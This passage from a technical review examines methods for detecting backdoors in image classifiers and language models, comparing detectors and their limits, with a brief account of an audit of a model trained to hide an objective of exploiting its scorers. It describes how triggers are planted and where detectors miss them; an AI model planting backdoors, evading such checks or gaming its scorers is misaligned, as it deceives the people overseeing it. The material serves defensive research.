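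Sikka and colleagues stress that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the suspect model's training data. That is true of the first three steps, but the network in the fourth step learned from hundreds of models with known labels (about 880 in round 2, or 80% of the collection). The test models came from the same collection and had the same kinds of triggers, so the results may be too optimistic for a buyer whose model comes from somewhere else.

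### One picture for a whole class

Akhtar and Jalwana keep the pixels but drop the single input. Their method builds a picture for a class, starting from black:

1. Subtract the current picture from each image in a batch of 128.
2. Compute the average gradient that would move these altered images towards the class.
3. Update the picture in that direction, or in the opposite one if it works better.
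4. Shrink the picture if its length exceeds a fixed limit, and repeat 650 times.

A clean-up stage then uses the network's own activations to suppress noise, and the whole process runs a second time. Without the limit on length, the method could exaggerate a few influential pixels instead of producing a recognisable shape. The repeated subtraction may explain how a trigger can emerge from clean images. After the first round, the gradients are computed on altered images, and once these contain a faint part of the trigger, the gradients can lead to the rest.

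This makes the result closer to feature synthesis than to an ordinary attribution map. Akhtar and Jalwana already knew the attacker's target class when they found traces of triggers in their poisoned networks, and they didn't measure how often people would recognise an unfamiliar trigger. Generating one picture for VGG-16 took about 19 minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, a buyer who doesn't know the target would need about 13 days to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and somebody would then have to look at the pictures.

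### Attribution to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that measures how well a small set of trusted images can account for the model's answer to a new one, rather than scoring pixels or units. The method makes many copies of the network, each with small random changes to the weights, and records each copy's loss on the trusted images and on the new image. It uses the original network's prediction as the new image's label. If the network handles two images in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy, so the method treats a low correlation with all the trusted images as a warning.

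The first poisoned two-pixel model shows why this can work. Written with its weights, it is

f(x, t) = a·x + c·ReLU(u·t + b), with a = 1, c = 10, u = 1 and b = −0.5

Suppose each copy changes all four numbers by small independent amounts of the same typical size. On ordinary images only the change in a matters, so the outputs for any two ordinary images have a correlation of 1 across the copies. On the triggered image (1, 1), the changes in b and u each have ten times the effect of the change in a, and the correlation with an ordinary image falls to about 0.07. The detector can pick out the triggered image because the unit is inactive on ordinary images, which is also why maps of those images don't show the backdoor.

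Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with up to seven kinds of attack each. They used a score that combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the loss of accuracy on clean images:

score = (fall in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that lowers the attack's success from 100% to 4% but also lowers accuracy by ten points scores 0.93. The program's best version that checks images one at a time also averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best earlier method. The average rose to 0.97 when the program could wait and compare all incoming images with each other. In these tests, the attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. When they poisoned 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 for checking images one at a time and 0.70 for comparing them all.

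The figures for their method and STRIP are based on the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a user couldn't identify without triggered images. The user could instead choose a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of the trusted images, but the results might be worse. The method also needs the weights, images on which the network is known to work normally, and far more computation than checking activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation. The method also works on language models because it doesn't depend on pixels.

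### What each detector adds

| Detector | What receives the scores | What it adds | What the checker needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues, Anders and colleagues | Pixels | Comparison of many maps | Many images, some with the cue |
| Høyheim and colleagues | Features of a data record | Comparison of many records | Data in which the trigger occurs |
| *SentiNet* | Pixels | Pasting the region onto other images | The triggered input and clean images |
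| Februus | Pixels | Removing and repainting the region | The triggered input |
| NeuronInspect | Pixels | Comparison of maps between classes | Clean images |
| Sikka and colleagues | Internal units | Exciting the units | Clean images and hundreds of labelled models |
| Akhtar and Jalwana | Pixels of a new picture | Repeatedly altering the images | Images and a person to judge the result |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Trusted examples | Altering the weights | The triggered input and trusted images |

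Most of these detectors get their evidence either from data that already contain the cue or from changing something and rerunning the network. The attribution scores mainly narrow the search. Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid, for example, contains 11,025 possible rectangles. For a single suspicious photograph, pasting each one onto 100 images would take about 1.1 million runs, while pasting only the one Grad-CAM highlights takes 100.

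That saving is useful when there is a suspicious photograph to examine. A buyer who has only a model and clean images must choose among NeuronInspect, the class pictures and the excitation of internal units. The third method had by far the largest test described here, and it did little better than chance when the backdoor affected a single class.

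## Token attribution in language models with planted triggers

In a language model, the trigger may be one odd word in a long prompt, and attribution scores words instead of pixels. A suspicious word is easier to test than a suspicious part of a photograph, because a checker can delete the word and run the model again, whereas covering part of a photograph means choosing something to put in its place.

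### From pixels to tokens

A language model replaces each token of its input with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The gradient for token k is therefore also a list, ∂F/∂eₖ, where F is the output being explained and eₖ is the embedding. To get one score per token, the user can take the length of the gradient or multiply it by the embedding:

length score = ‖∂F/∂eₖ‖

product score = eₖ · ∂F/∂eₖ

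The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a token's embedding, while the dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the token contributes to the output. A token can score high on the first and zero on the second. If the embedding is (4, 3) and the gradient is (3, −4), the length is 5 and the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0.

The gradient is also less informative for text than for images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. For a word like "cf", the gradient describes a change that nobody could make to the prompt. Deleting or replacing the word is a much larger change, and the gradient may predict its effect badly.

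The user must also choose F. A classifier has one logit per class, but a model that writes text produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so an answer of 200 tokens offers 200 sets of logits to explain. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model continue English prompts in French. They explained only the first step of the answer, using

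M = (sum of the logits of some French tokens) − (sum of the logits of some English tokens)

The French tokens (up to 20) came from the beginnings of reference French continuations, and the English tokens came from six common words such as "the" and "and". This choice is sensible for someone who knows that the backdoor switches the language to French, but an auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't define M.

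The sums also bring back the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in logits. With 20 French tokens and six English ones, adding 1 to every logit raises M by 14, although the probabilities stay the same. Averaging the logits instead of summing them would avoid this.

### Combining gradients with attention

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, built a defence called X-GRAAD for models that classify text. It rests on the observation that a trigger word tends to dominate both the gradient and the attention weights. The score for token k is

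score(k) = (aₖ − 1) · gₖ/ḡ

Here gₖ is the length of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and ḡ is its average over the sentence. The term aₖ is the total attention that token k receives from all the tokens, averaged over every layer and head. The attention from each token sums to 1, so the average aₖ is exactly 1, and subtracting 1 from aₖ leaves the excess over that average.

Suppose a trigger receives four times the average attention and has five times the average gradient. Its score is (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary word with 1.2 times the average attention and 1.5 times the average gradient scores (1.2 − 1) × 1.5 = 0.3. A token that receives less attention than average gets a negative score however large its gradient is, so X-GRAAD would miss a trigger that worked without receiving much attention.

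X-GRAAD uses the highest token score as the score of the whole sentence. If that score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious word and classifies the sentence again. For most models, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on clean text, so X-GRAAD alters about one clean sentence in 20.

Das and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT and two smaller variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT, using rare strings such as "cf", "mn" and "tq" as triggers. They used three attacks: BadNets, which poisons the training data; RIPPLES, which also shapes the weights to make the backdoor harder to remove; and LWS, which learns word substitutions. The models classified film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) or news articles (AG's News). An appendix adds RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

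On BERT, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time after the defence in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. After ordinary retraining on clean data, they still succeeded at least 82% of the time. The defence was less effective in some tests on the other models. The table shows the worst case for each, next to the result of an older defence, ONION, in the same test.

| Model | Worst case for X-GRAAD | Attack success after X-GRAAD | Attack success after ONION |
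|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | BadNets, IMDb | 9.0% | 19.1% |
| ALBERT | LWS, SST-2 | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| RoBERTa | LWS, AG's News | 26.9% | 3.6% |
| DeBERTa | BadNets, AG's News | 48.5% | 3.9% |

ONION is a useful comparison because it uses nothing from inside the suspect model. It deletes words to which a separate language model assigns low probability, and "cf" in the middle of a film review is improbable whatever the classifier has learned. ONION is therefore a baseline much like the edge detector that Casper and colleagues compared with image maps. X-GRAAD did better than ONION in most of the tests, including all nine on BERT, so its scores seem to add some information. But X-GRAAD had serious problems with news articles on RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

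The exact zeros are puzzling because a classifier that misclassifies about 6% of clean news articles should put a few of them into the attacker's class without any trigger. Perhaps the count excluded such articles.

These figures are also not detection rates, because an attack fails only when the sentence exceeds the threshold, the trigger has the highest score in the sentence, and the altered spelling stops the trigger from working. A success rate near zero implies that all three conditions were nearly always met, since changing a harmless word would leave the trigger intact. It is unclear from the 48.5% on DeBERTa which condition failed.

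X-GRAAD needed a much lower threshold for ALBERT, the 65th percentile, so it alters about a third of clean sentences. Das and colleagues say this is because ALBERT reuses one attention block in every layer, which compresses the scores. They may be right, but a buyer with only clean text would have struggled to discover that the usual threshold was too high. In the LWS test on SST-2, ALBERT's clean accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and 92.4% with ONION.

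The defence also worked against triggers made of several words. With "james bond" as the trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 83% to 2.2%, and with "a crimson echo" it fell from 100% to 5.8%. In the examples that Das and colleagues show, BERT relied mainly on one word of each phrase, such as "bond" or "crimson", so altering that word was enough to disable the trigger. In "the silver quill", the tokeniser split the last word into "qui" and "ll", which received attribution scores of 22.7 and 10.3.

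All these triggers are particular words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative examples in which Integrated Gradients singled out a rare trigger word but did not single out any token when the trigger was a property of the whole text.

### An alarm on internal states, then a search for the word

X-GRAAD uses the same scores to detect an attack and to choose the suspected trigger word. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) separates these two tasks. It studies models that process images and text together, where the tampering is in the program code that comes with the model instead of the trained weights. The code adds a fixed vector to the model's activations when the trigger is present and adds zero otherwise. Attribution maps of prompts without the trigger therefore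 can't show the tampering, just as they can't show an inactive unit.

Their detector calculates the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and those of the next. Activations in neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, and a sudden added vector disturbs this pattern. The detector passes the similarities for each input to an Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detection method that splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate one example from the rest. The forest learns from clean inputs only.

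Attribution then finds the word that most influences the alarm's score. Because it explains that score rather than the model's answer, the researchers don't have to choose an output from a long answer. They tested BLIP, which finds images that match a text, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images.

| Result | BLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs that raised the alarm | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
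| Clean inputs that raised the alarm | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger word ranked first by attribution | 1,410 of 1,500 (94.0%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) |
| Removing or correcting that word cancelled the alarm | 1,318 of 1,500 (87.8%) | 491 of 500 (98.2%) |

On BLIP, attribution identified the trigger word in more inputs than the alarm detected, so Briglia and colleagues must have scored attribution on all the triggered inputs, including some that raised no alarm. In practice, people would run attribution only after an alarm. The share of triggered inputs that both raise the alarm and lead to the right word must be between 86.4% and 92.4%, depending on how often both steps fail on the same input.

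The false alarms matter more. Suppose one BLIP query in 1,000 contains the trigger. Out of 100,000 queries, the alarm would catch about 92 of the 100 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 9,900 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right. Attribution alone doesn't filter out the false alarms, because every sentence has a most influential word. An operator could count which of these words recur, but on Qwen3-VL the trigger was "image" or "images", which people often type when asking about a picture.

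The cancelled alarms are good evidence that the named words caused most of the correct alarms, but they don't show how well the method would work on other kinds of tampering. Briglia and colleagues calibrated and tested it on a vector added at a single layer, and they warn that an attacker could make the disturbance less visible.

### High attribution without control

An auditor can ask which part of the network carried a word's effect, instead of which word mattered. Antoun and colleagues did this with Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers had planted triggers in them. One three-word phrase makes a model continue English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

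Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, hⱼ is zero for most features. One feature might represent French text and another the trigger phrase.

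They scored each feature by gradient times activation:

Aⱼ = hⱼ · ∂M/∂hⱼ

This is gradient times input applied inside the network. It estimates how much M would fall if hⱼ dropped to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. One backward pass gives the estimate for every feature, whereas testing the features directly takes a separate run for each.

They also ablated the chosen features, setting them to zero on triggered prompts, and measured how often the model still wrote French. In steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched to French. Each test used 100 prompts, and a language-identification program labelled the continuations.

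The results below are for the French trigger in the eight-billion-parameter model. They come from two autoencoders, one at layer 15 and one at layer 31, the last layer.

| Test | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| French on clean prompts with the best steering | 89% | at most 3% |
| French on triggered prompts before ablation | 82% | 71% |
| French on triggered prompts after ablation | 3% | 77% |

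At layer 31, three features were among the 20 highest by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. Yet ablating all three did not suppress the French, and steering with them almost never produced any.

A likely reason here is that a feature can raise M without deciding the outcome. Suppose the best French word leads the best English word by 8 points, and the three features contribute 4 of them. Removing the features leaves a lead of 4, so the model still writes the French word. The attribution is accurate, but the other features are enough to keep the French word ahead. Gradient times activation can also mislead when the slope changes between the current activation and zero, as it does when an output saturates, but that is probably not the main reason here because very little computation follows the last layer.

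Antoun and colleagues interpret the layer-31 features similarly, as traces of a language choice the model has already made. The feature that best distinguished triggered prompts from the controls mainly promoted common French words and also responded to many inputs without the trigger.

The tests also measured different things. Attribution explained the first step of the answer, while the interventions measured the language of up to 64 new tokens. The networks differed slightly too, because the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction during ablation but added the reconstruction error back for attribution.

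A feature that reliably indicates the trigger doesn't necessarily control the model's output either. One feature in the attention output at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from the controls perfectly, but steering with the candidate features from that autoencoder produced French at most 1% of the time, and ablating them didn't make French output less frequent. The steering result is weaker evidence than the ablation result because the steering strength depended on how active the feature gets on clean prompts, which may be close to zero for a feature that responds only to the trigger.

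A checker can therefore use attribution to choose what to test, since it takes little compute, but a high score for an internal feature is no reason to expect that removing the feature will remove the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues' ranking rule classed 105 of 130 candidate features as "drivers", so the label barely narrows the search.

### Separating the trigger from the altered weights

A triggered prompt in a poisoned model differs from ordinary use in two ways at once: the text contains something new, and the weights have changed. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separated these by running a clean and a poisoned model on the same text with and without the trigger. For each of the four runs, they calculated the margin

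g = (logit of the attacker's class) − (logit of the correct class)

Let C and P stand for the clean and poisoned models, with a subscript t when the trigger is present. The total shift then splits into three parts:

g(Pₜ) − g(C) = [g(Cₜ) − g(C)] + [g(P) − g(C)] + I

I = [g(Pₜ) − g(P)] − [g(Cₜ) − g(C)]

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the altered weights on clean text. The interaction, I, is the part of the shift that appears only when the trigger and the altered weights are both present. The three parts add up exactly to the total shift because the other terms cancel.

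The first poisoned two-pixel model is an example of this, with its single output as g. The clean model outputs 1 with or without the trigger, and the poisoned model outputs 1 without it and 6 with it. So the trigger effect and the weight effect are both 0, and the interaction is 5.

Zeng and colleagues report the split for three backdoors in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which they had trained to sort news articles by topic. The triggers were a rare token, a natural phrase and a sentence style. The attacker planted each backdoor by adding its trigger to training texts and changing their labels.

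| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 (89.1%) |

So at least 86.6% of the shift was interaction. A competent attacker would aim for this, since a large weight effect would damage the model's accuracy on clean inputs. The large interaction share doesn't prove that the backdoor sits in separate, normally inactive parts of the network, because the other poisoned toy model, ReLU(x + 5t), has the same four outputs and the same split even though its only unit is active on ordinary images.

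To look inside, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and scored each feature by its activation multiplied by how strongly its direction favours the attacker's class over the correct one. This is gradient times activation for a feature that feeds straight into the logits, and it ignores anything that later layers do with the feature. They then compared the average activations of the highest-scoring features in the four runs. These are examples of the four types they found:

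| Type of feature | Clean model | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The proportions of feature types depended on how the attacker poisoned the data. When the attacker changed the labels, interaction features were the most common type in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, at 47% of the total. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Mixed features were the most common type in these attacks, again in all 27 combinations, at 46% of the total.

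This gives the inactive-unit argument some support in language models, but only for part of each backdoor. An interaction feature is barely active on ordinary text, so attribution on that text will hardly show it. A mixed feature is always active and would get a score, but the score need not look suspicious, because the feature also contributes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced the activations of suspicious features with values from a reference model. The attacks succeeded at most 15.4% of the time when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and at most 28.2% when it was the original pretrained model. They present this as confirmation that the features they had identified cause the backdoor. But they chose the features for this test by how far their activations on the inputs to be protected differed from those on clean text, rather than by attribution.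 The experiment shows that changing unusual features can disarm a backdoor, but it doesn't test whether the features with the highest attribution cause it. The results from Gaperon are a reason not to assume they do.

The reported success rates are also the lowest the team found without much loss of accuracy, and a user would need triggered inputs to identify the settings that produced them. A user who has a clean fine-tuned model could use that model instead.

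### Audits by people who don't know the behaviour

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour it produced. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The paper's summary credits sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. It doesn't list token attribution, so the experiment provides no evidence that token attribution helps.

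A hidden objective is also harder to find with token attribution than a trigger word is. It may slightly affect many answers without any single word in the prompt being responsible, and the auditor has to find an answer that reveals the objective before using attribution to explain that answer.

Antoun and colleagues approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger phrases. At layer 15 of the larger model, steering with one feature made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another made it write German on 93%. But they still needed triggered prompts to pick out the candidate features. They also couldn't use ablation to check whether these two features carried the backdoor, because the autoencoders' reconstructions had already disrupted the backdoor. A model that can write French and German may well have such features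 without any backdoor.
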